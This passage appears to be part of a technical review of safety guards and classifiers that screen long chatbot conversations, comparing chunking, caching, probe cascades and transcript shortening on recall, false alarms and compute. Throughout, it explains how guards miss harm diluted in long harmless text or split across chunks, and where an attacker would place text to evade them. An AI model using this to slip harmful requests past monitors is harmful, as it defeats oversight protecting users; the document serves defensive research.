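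Chunking produces false alarms for the same reason as the Gemini probes that used the maximum. A guard that wrongly flags 1% of harmless chunks flags 47% of harmless 64-chunk transcripts, by the formula 1 − (1 − p)^N. With a rate of 0.1% per chunk, it flags 6%. A guard could wrongly flag only about one in 128,000 harmless chunks if it were to hold 64-chunk transcripts to the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reached on production traffic.

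Chen and colleagues measured the false-positive rate for every chunk length without the routing table. The results table gives the rates in percent, with the number of chunks in parentheses.

| Text length | 64-word chunks | 128-word chunks | 256-word chunks | 512-word chunks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 21.8 (4) | 17.8 (2) | 14.2 (1) | 14.2 (1) |
| 1,024 | 30.8 (16) | 24.9 (8) | 20.8 (4) | 16.6 (2) |
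| 4,096 | 44.3 (64) | 35.2 (32) | 27.8 (16) | 22.2 (8) |
| 16,384 | 64.2 (256) | 48.9 (128) | 39.1 (64) | 29.7 (32) |
| 32,768 | 75.5 (512) | 57.7 (256) | 45.4 (128) | 34.9 (64) |

Three cells have 64 chunks, and their rates of 44%, 39% and 35% are fairly close to the formula's 47%. But the chunks don't all carry the same risk. One or two contain the safe example, which often looks dangerous, and the rest contain only filler. If the 14.2% in the first row is the risk from the example, then the increase from one 256-word chunk to four implies that the guards wrongly flag about 2.6% of filler chunks. At that rate, if errors were independent, 128 chunks would give false alarms on 97% of texts, but the measured rate was 45%. Errors evidently cluster in certain texts and certain guards, so extrapolating from short transcripts with the formula overestimates false alarms on long ones.

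The filler makes chunking look better than it is. The team had filtered out much of the Wikipedia text that would trigger false alarms when a guard reads a chunk alone, but a developer can't filter customers' conversations this way.

Chunking therefore restores recall but not the accuracy that guards have on short texts. With 512-word chunks, the F1 at 32,768 words implies a recall of about 79%, the same as the unchanged guards reach on 256 words. The false-positive rate is 35% instead of 14%. A higher threshold for transcripts with many chunks might be a better compromise, but the team didn't test one. Requiring two unsafe chunks, much as He and colleagues require several suspicious windows, would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss the message about the dog if the whole message fell into one chunk.

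Sharpening lowered the false-positive rate on both sets of padded responses, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%, even though it keeps every "unsafe" verdict from the first reading and so can't correct harmless texts that the guard labeled unsafe. The drop presumably comes from harmless texts for which the guard's first output couldn't be parsed, which counts as a false alarm. If so, part of sharpening's benefit on these sets comes from fixing the output format rather than from recognizing harm better.

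### The cost in tokens

Chen and colleagues also compared how many tokens the guards processed with the routing table and in a single ordinary reading. Chunking required 1.44 times as many tokens as the ordinary reading at 256 words and 2.94 times as many at 32,768 words. Sharpening required between 1.48 and 1.76 times as many.

Reading a transcript first whole and then in chunks can more than double the number of tokens the guard processes, because it rereads its instructions with each chunk. If the instructions take 300 tokens and a 256-word chunk takes about 340, the chunked reading alone uses almost twice as many tokens as the text contains.

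The procedure would use more compute on ordinary traffic than in the test. It stops after the first reading if the guard labels the text unsafe, which happened often in the test because 58% of the texts were unsafe. Nearly all real conversations are harmless, so nearly all of them would need the second step. Where that step is sharpening, the procedure would use about twice the compute of a single reading.

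Sharpening also requires access to the guard's attention scores, so a developer who uses a closed guard through another company's service can only use chunking.

### Matching the examples to the length

In *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, Ronchetti (2026) studies kNNGuard, a classifier that requires no training. It stores 50 allowed and 50 forbidden example prompts. It runs a language model on each new prompt and takes the activations at the last token in nine layers. In each layer it finds the 13 most similar examples, and the prompt's score depends on how many of them are forbidden, with closer examples counting more.

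The audit used natural prompts from a public safety dataset, without inserted passages. Averaged over two models with 4 billion parameters, this method's AUROC was 0.742 on prompts of up to 256 tokens and 0.554, close to chance, on prompts of more than 1,000 tokens. Replacing the short examples with long ones raised the AUROC on long prompts to 0.722. Ronchetti also read the activations at every 256th token, scored each reading and averaged the two highest scores, which raised the AUROC further to 0.828.

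Most of the recovery, 0.168 of 0.274, therefore came from comparing long prompts with long examples. The activations at the last token drift as a text gets longer, so a long prompt, harmful or not, doesn't closely resemble any of the short examples. This part of the failure comes from that drift, not from dilution. A probe or guard trained on short texts may have the same problem.

The further gain from reading at many points could reflect dilution, but these prompts are a poor test of it because the signs of harm ran through the whole text. kNNGuard also includes a small text encoder that reads only the first 256 tokens. On long examples, the encoder alone reached an AUROC of 0.894, higher than the activations reached with every improvement. It could not catch a message about the dog in the middle of a long chat, because it would not read that far.

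Unlike chunking, Ronchetti's window pooling has the model read the whole prompt once, so it needs no extra passes. The activations at each point draw on all the text before it, so a later window's score can still reflect an earlier turn. Averaging the top two scores did slightly better than taking the maximum (0.828 against 0.815), but the difference is well within the margin of error.

### Splitting by meaning

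Cutting a text every 256 words can split a thought across two chunks. *RST-Guarder* (Zhang and Wan, 2026) instead divides long chatbot responses by their structure. Its parser is based on rhetorical structure theory, which describes how parts of a text relate, such as when one explains or qualifies another. An existing guard scores each segment, and a probabilistic procedure combines the scores step by step through the hierarchy of relations. Like chunking, the method requires no new training.

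Zhang and Wan report better detection of harmful content across several benchmarks and a range of guards, with significantly fewer false positives. Chunking increased false positives in the main test, so how a method combines the scores matters as much as how it splits the transcript. A plausible reason for the improvement is that a single suspicious segment no longer decides the verdict.

The method may work less well on conversations than on single responses. A long response usually has one author and one subject. A parser finds fewer relations between the parts of a chat that moves from roses to the dog and back.

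### Harm that no single chunk contains

The main objection to splitting is that some harm is only visible when several chunks are read together. In a 24,000-word chat, the three questions about slug pellets, the dog's food and the neighbours' holiday could easily fall in three different chunks. The guard would correctly label each chunk safe, and the transcript would pass. Splitting can also separate a question from its innocent explanation, which makes a false alarm more likely.

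The main test can't measure this loss, because every harmful passage in it is harmful on its own. The attack collections can't measure it either, because each prompt contains its request in one piece. The average gain of 21.8 points therefore applies only to harm that fits into one chunk.

The closest thing to a direct test is a second task in Ronchetti's audit, in which kNNGuard judges whether an answer agrees with the passage before it. On inputs of more than 1,000 tokens, adding the intermediate readings lowered the AUROC from 0.607 to 0.562. All but the last reading came before the answer was complete, so they couldn't show whether it agreed with the passage. The drop fits the objection, but it is weak evidence because both figures are near chance and their confidence intervals overlap.

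If the transcript is split into separate 256-word chunks, a boundary would cut the 75-word message about the dog in about 29% of its possible positions. Overlapping the chunks can prevent this. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a report on a family of small open guard models, describes windows that each start half a window after the previous one, so any message up to half a window long fits inside at least one window. This much overlap also doubles the amount of text to classify.

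Researchers still need to test how much the overlap helps. HaloGuard's main results come from seven collections of prompts that average at most about 130 words, so they are weak evidence about long inputs. Ronchetti used overlapping windows for the text encoder but did not compare them with non-overlapping ones. Overlap only helps when a cut falls within a message or between neighbouring ones, so it does not help connect two questions that are 10,000 words apart. Cutting a transcript only between turns would also keep most messages whole, without making the classifier read any text twice.

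Another reply is to keep the verdict on the whole transcript alongside the verdicts on the chunks, as Chen and colleagues' procedure does, so that the combination catches everything the guard would have caught without splitting. When they removed the rule that keeps an "unsafe" verdict from the first reading, the average over the five sets fell by only 0.1 points, from 83.6 to 83.4. But these sets contain no harm that can only be recognized from several chunks together, so the test can't establish whether the rule answers the objection.

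When harm appears only when the parts of a transcript are read together, the combination can detect it only as well as the guard does when reading the whole transcript. Llama Guard 3 missed nearly all of Shen and colleagues' harmful conversations, so keeping its whole-transcript verdict would add almost nothing.

A second stage that relates the chunks to one another is the most promising way to recover the connections lost by encoding them separately. Hu and colleagues tested a trained version, and their detector missed far more jailbreaks without the part that relates the turns. This is good evidence that a second stage can recover those connections, but their second stage had to be trained on labelled conversations, so it doesn't fix an existing guard.

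The second stage of Zhang and Wan's method needs no training, but it combines the segments' safety scores, not their content. If each of the three questions gets a low score, the second stage has no information showing that they all concern the same dog. Hu and colleagues' detector passes on a summary of each turn, so its second stage still has some of the content. A developer with an ordinary guard could try something similar by collecting the most suspicious chunks and classifying them together as one short text. This would work only if the guard gave the relevant chunks at least slightly higher scores than the chunks about roses.

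## What it costs to score the full history at every turn

Chen and colleagues' chunking procedure reads a long text about three times. A classifier that monitors a live chat may read the same history dozens of times, because each new turn can change the verdict on the whole conversation.

### Counting the tokens

Suppose a chat has T turns of m tokens each, and a guard model reads the whole transcript after every turn. It reads m tokens after the first turn, 2m after the second and Tm after the last, which adds up to

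m + 2m + … + Tm = m·T(T + 1)/2.

A transcript of 50 turns at 400 tokens each has 20,000 tokens, but the guard reads 510,000 because it rereads the full history at every turn. If the chat goes on to 100 turns, the transcript doubles and the number of tokens the guard reads roughly quadruples, to 2.02 million. The guard's instructions add little, since reading 300 tokens of instructions 50 times would add only 15,000 tokens.

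A guard that can stop the chatbot mid-answer has to read more. If every second turn in the 50-turn chat is an answer, and the guard rereads the whole conversation so far after every 50 tokens of an answer, it reads about 2 million tokens for these checks alone.

Scoring the transcript only after every fifth turn reduces the guard's reading to 110,000 tokens, but the guard may not read a harmful answer until four turns after the user does. Scoring each turn on its own reduces the reading further, to 20,000 tokens, but the guard then can't connect the slug pellets with the neighbours' holiday.

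### What a prefix cache saves

Most of the 510,000 tokens are text that the guard has already read. For every token, each attention layer computes a key, which later tokens use to score it, and a value, which is the content they take from it. In a model that reads from left to right, the keys and values depend only on the token itself and the text before it, so they stay valid as the conversation grows. A prefix cache stores them, so the guard processes only the new text after each turn. Over the whole chat, this reduces the total from 510,000 tokens to about 20,000.

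The vLLM documentation page *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains how vLLM, a program for running language models, does this. It cuts the text into blocks and gives each block a code computed from its own tokens and all the tokens before it. For each new request, it looks up the codes from the beginning and reuses the blocks that match. It stores only full blocks, so with blocks of four tokens, a request that shares its first ten tokens with an earlier one can reuse eight. When memory runs short, the program discards the blocks that have been unused longest, so if a user returns to a chat the next morning, the guard may have to read the whole history again.

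The same method works within a single answer. *C-SafeGen* (2026) checks an answer claim by claim, and its guard stores the keys and values for the claims it has already checked. If the chatbot has to rewrite a claim, the guard can continue from there without rereading the earlier claims.

Caching only works if the guard reads from left to right. In a model like BERT, each token's encoding also depends on the text after it, so a new turn changes the results for all the earlier turns. Hu and colleagues' detector could avoid this problem because it encodes each turn separately.

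The text must also match from the first token. *Don't Break the Cache* (2026) explains that a single different token at the start forces the model to recompute everything. Fixed instructions should therefore come before the transcript, and anything that changes, such as the time or the number of turns, should come after it.

She and colleagues' guard prompts mostly follow this order, with the safety policy first, then the conversation, then a request for a verdict. But the opening line contains the word "User" when the guard checks a user's prompt and "Agent" when it checks an answer. Because the two guard prompts differ almost from the start, a developer who ran both checks on every exchange would need two caches, and the guard would process about 40,000 tokens in the example instead of 20,000. Moving that word to the end of the guard prompt would let both checks share one cache.

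Scoring a sliding window can take more compute than scoring the full history. Suppose the guard receives only the latest ten turns, or 4,000 tokens. From the eleventh turn on, the window starts one turn later each time, so nothing after the instructions matches the cache and the guard must process all 4,000 tokens at every turn. Over the whole chat, it processes 164,000 tokens, eight times as many as with the full history and a cache. Dropping the oldest five turns together whenever the window is full would reduce this to 36,000.

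A short window keeps each call fast. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a production system that combines prefix caching with a limited context and a one-token verdict. In tests with at most 4,096 tokens of context, the system met its target of completing 90% of guard calls in under 100 milliseconds. Those tests don't show how long the guard would take on a 20,000-token transcript.

The short verdict matters because, according to vLLM, caching saves time on reading the prompt but not on writing the output. A guard that writes 300 tokens of reasoning before each verdict would write 15,000 tokens over the 50 turns, even with a cache.

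Caching may save developers who rent a model less than the token counts suggest. According to *Silent and Costly* (2026), which studies caching mistakes in AI agents, cached input can cost about one-tenth of the normal price. In the example, 490,000 of the 510,000 tokens are repeats. At a tenth of the price, they cost as much as 49,000 new tokens, so the total bill is the same as for 69,000 new tokens. That is about a seventh of the price without caching but more than three times the price of reading the transcript once. The cached part of the bill still grows with the square of the number of turns, and after 21 turns it is larger than the part for new text.

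### Memory and the remaining attention work

The cache takes up a lot of memory. Take a guard built on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, which has 32 layers. For every token, each layer stores 8 keys and 8 values, and each of these is a list of 128 numbers. At 16 bits, or 2 bytes, per number, a token needs

32 × 16 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes,

so the 20,000-token chat needs about 2.6 GB. The model itself takes about 16 GB at the same precision, so the caches for six such chats take up as much memory as the guard. A provider with thousands of open chats has to choose between keeping these caches while users think about their next message and rereading the history when they reply.

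Even with caching, the number of attention scores grows with the square of the transcript's length, so a chat twice as long needs about four times as many. The model computes a score for each token paired with itself and with every earlier token, so a transcript of L tokens needs L(L + 1)/2 scores per attention head. For 20,000 tokens, that is about 200 million. Without a cache, the 50 separate readings need about 3.4 billion because each one recomputes the scores for earlier turns.

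Cunningham and colleagues estimate a model's work at two operations per parameter for each token, which comes to 16 billion operations per token for the Llama guard. Their estimate leaves out the work of attention that grows with the length of the context. This omission matters little at 20,000 tokens. Attention adds about half a million operations for each earlier token, so it takes as much work as the rest of the model only when about 30,000 tokens come before the current one. At the end of a million-token transcript, it would take more than 30 times as much work as the rest of the model.

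### What repeated scoring buys

Scoring after every turn lets the guard read a harmful message before later text dilutes it. If the system keeps an "unsafe" verdict once the guard has given it, later text about roses can't hide the message. This is an inference from how the scoring works. LongGuard scored each text only once, so it did not test this.

Suppose the 100-token message about the dog comes after 500 tokens of gardening advice. When the guard first reads the message, harmful tokens make up 17% of the chat. The earlier formula for a single attention head, with a score advantage of 3, gives the message 80% of the attention. If the guard read the chat only after it had grown to 32,000 tokens, the message would get 6%.

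Earlier turns can still dilute the message. If the user talks about roses for 31,900 tokens and then asks about the dog, the message gets the same 6% the first time the guard reads it. An attacker who knows the system keeps its verdicts would therefore put the harmless text first. The message would at least be at the end of the input, a position that helped the guards in LongGuard on all but the longest prompts.

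A sliding window limits this earlier dilution. In a window of 4,096 tokens, the dog message always makes up at least 2.4% of the input and gets about a third of the attention. The message later drops out of the window, but that doesn't matter if the system keeps its verdicts, because the guard has already had several chances to flag it. The guard can still miss harm spread over many turns, since the earlier questions may be gone by the time the last one arrives.

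Keeping verdicts is particularly important when the guard judges only the newest message. She and colleagues instructed the guard to assess "ONLY THE LAST" message. A guard that follows this instruction will label the next question about roses safe even if it flagged the previous message, so the system has to store the flag.

The developer can also replay a finished transcript turn by turn with a prefix cache and flag it if any verdict is "unsafe". If the closing request for a verdict takes 60 tokens, 50 verdicts add only 3,000 tokens to the 20,000 in the transcript. The replay therefore takes much less compute than LongGuard's chunking procedure on long texts, and each verdict still reflects the earlier turns.

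Each new scoring also adds a chance of a false alarm, just as each extra chunk does. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per scoring, 50 independent scorings would flag 4.9% of harmless conversations. The actual share should be lower because consecutive scorings cover almost the same text.

Developers can measure the combined effect by replaying whole harmless conversations and recording the highest score each one reaches. They can then use those scores to set the threshold. A threshold based on scores from single readings will produce more false alarms than expected.

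Keeping the first verdict also makes false alarms permanent. Someone who asks which slug pellets are dangerous to dogs may explain two turns later that he owns a Labrador, which would lower the score if the guard rescored the whole conversation. The system could instead use the flag to trigger a review by a stronger model that also receives the later turns.

### Anthropic's exchange classifier and probe

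The exchange classifier that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 uses caching and also keeps its earlier verdicts. It reads the user's prompt, then reads the answer in batches of tokens as the chatbot writes it, each in the context of the conversation so far. A single flag blocks the rest of the answer. Prompt caching makes these repeated checks practical, but the classifier still used 50% more compute than the earlier system because a larger model now read the answers.

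To reduce the compute required, the team built a cascade, in which one classifier reads everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a second. The first model used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The team could give the first model a low threshold because its flags lead only to a second check, not to a refusal. This system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. An updated second-stage model and other optimisations had already reduced compute about threefold, so the cascade contributed slightly less than a factor of two.

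The final system replaces the first model with a probe on the chatbot's own activations, taken from every layer. At each token, the probe estimates whether the exchange is harmful. It smooths its scores with a moving average that gives the newest tokens the most weight and requires storing only one number between tokens. The team estimates that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

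When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange. The final score weights the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The probe's score still counts because the probe and the classifier make different mistakes. On a set of attacks collected from hired attackers, the two together let fewer harmful answers through than either did alone, although the team chose the weights for that comparison on the same test data.

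The table compares the four systems. The vulnerabilities are attacks that got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Compute (earlier system = 100) | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Refused production traffic, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036 |
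| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050 |

The final system used about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and eight times less than the first cascade. In a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025 to January 2026, the probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the next stage. The system ran in the background during this trial and did not block anyone.

The drop in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% overstates the improvement, because the team's own implementation of the earlier design refused only 0.073% of queries, and two other systems refused fewer than the final one. The new design's main advantage is therefore that it uses less compute, not that it raises fewer false alarms. The rate is per query, so a long conversation is more likely to include at least one refusal.

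It isn't clear that the final system is also harder to attack than the first cascade. The attackers found one vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. At the first cascade's rate they would have found 1.7 on average, so the difference could easily be chance.

These results also provide little evidence about dilution. The attackers were trying to get past the system by any means, not testing whether it would detect one harmful message in a long harmless chat. The comparison of probes with separate classifiers also limited conversations to 20,000 tokens.

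The saving may be smaller in long chats. The 50-turn example has 25 exchanges of 800 tokens each. If the probe passed on a random 5.5% of them, and the second classifier had no cache and processed the full history each time, it would process about 14,300 tokens on average. An exchange classifier with a cache would process 20,000 tokens to check every exchange, so the cascade would process only 28% fewer. In chats of more than 35 exchanges, the second classifier would process more tokens than the exchange classifier. Suspicious exchanges probably cluster in a few conversations, though, where the second classifier could keep a cache after first processing the history. The cascade also saves memory, since it needs no cache for chats that the probe never passes on.

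### The Gemini cascade

The cascade that Kramár and colleagues tested uses two thresholds for the probe's score. A prompt that scores below the lower threshold counts as safe, and one that scores above the upper threshold counts as an attack. Only prompts in between go to Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose classification is final. This cascade sends the second stage the cases where the probe is least certain, unlike Anthropic's system, which sends the most suspicious exchanges.

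A cascade of this kind had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about one fiftieth of the inference cost. The probe costs less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as the language models, so nearly all of the cascade's cost comes from the prompts the probe passes on to Flash. If those prompts are of average length, the cost implies that Flash reads about 2% of all prompts. For the cascade with the lowest error, the paper gives this share as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, so the saving at that setting may be smaller.

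The error bars overlap for most settings, so the evidence that the cascade is more accurate than Flash alone is weak. It is much clearer that the cascade costs far less than running Flash on everything.

As with the probes, the cascade's overall error doesn't show how it handles long inputs, and the team didn't report its misses on long attacks separately. Flash missed only 6% of long attacks when it read everything, but in the cascade it never reads a prompt that the probe scores below the lower threshold. A probe that averages its scores over all tokens would keep most long attacks from reaching Flash, so the first stage's pooling rule limits how much harm the second stage can catch.

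### Keeping only the user's turns

A developer can also shorten the transcript before the guard reads it. In *Defensive M2S*, Kim (2026) removed the chatbot's answers and combined the user's messages into a single text, formatted as a bulleted list, a numbered list or lines of Python code. Kim then trained three guards on 779 conversations in each format and, for comparison, on the full conversations.

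The main test consists of 2,037 conversations in which a user tries to get harmful content from a chatbot over several turns. These are the guards' average recall figures over three training runs, in percent:

| Guard model | Full conversation | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Python code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 75.1 | 24.1 | 24.5 | 17.2 |
| Nemotron-Safety-Guard-8B | 99.0 | 67.6 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
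| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 54.9 | 93.8 | 33.6 | 30.6 |

For Qwen3Guard, the bulleted list cut the average input by 94.6%, from 3,231 tokens to 173, and recall rose by 39 points. The other two guards lost recall in every format. LlamaGuard's recall fell from 75% to 24% with the bulleted list, and Nemotron's fell from 99% to 88% in its best format.

Qwen3Guard's recall fell to 34% on the numbered list, which contains the same messages as the bulleted list but with numbers in place of dashes. If the guard had improved on bulleted lists because the chatbot's answers no longer diluted the user's messages, the numbered list should have helped about as much. When Kim trained the guard on all three formats together, its recall on bulleted lists was only 31%. The gain therefore seems to depend on a particular match between guard and format. Qwen3Guard's recall on full conversations is also odd, because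 it was exactly 54.9% in all three training runs, while recall for every other combination of guard and format varied.

Recall could also have risen because the guards flagged more conversations of every kind. Kim reports no false-positive rates for the main test, and none at all for Qwen3Guard or Nemotron. The only published rates are for one training run of LlamaGuard on a second set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. It caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged one or two of the harmless conversations, depending on the format. But the same guard caught only about a quarter of the attacks in the main test, so its results on the second set may not apply elsewhere. The missing rates matter because in Shen and colleagues' test, GPT-5.2 also caught more attacks when it read only the user's questions, but it blocked twice as many harmless conversations.

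Kim's paper also reports a 93-fold reduction in tokens, but this is for training, not for use in a live chat. Training on the shortened conversations took 169,000 tokens, compared with 15.7 million for the full ones. Of the 15.7 million, 7.3 million are text that a language model would have to read to write the chatbot's answers, which a developer who already has complete conversations wouldn't need. The other 8.5 million come from training on every prefix of every conversation, so this part grows in the same way as the number of tokens read when scoring after every turn. The shortened version uses each conversation only once. If the full version did too, the reduction would be roughly ninefold.

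Removing the chatbot's answers reduces processing more when the chatbot writes a larger share of the conversation. In Kim's test, users' messages made up only about 5% of the text. In the example with 50 equal turns, removing the answers would halve the transcript, so a guard with a cache would process 10,000 tokens instead of 20,000. A prefix cache still works because new messages go at the end.

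Removing the chatbot's answers also raises the harmful message's share of the text, but only once. In the 32,000-token gardening chat, if half of the text is the chatbot's, the dog message's share rises from 0.3% to 0.6%, then falls again as the user keeps writing about roses. The guard also loses any evidence in the answers, so it can't detect whether the chatbot refused to help with the poisoning or named a dose, and it can't catch a harmful answer to a question that looked innocent.
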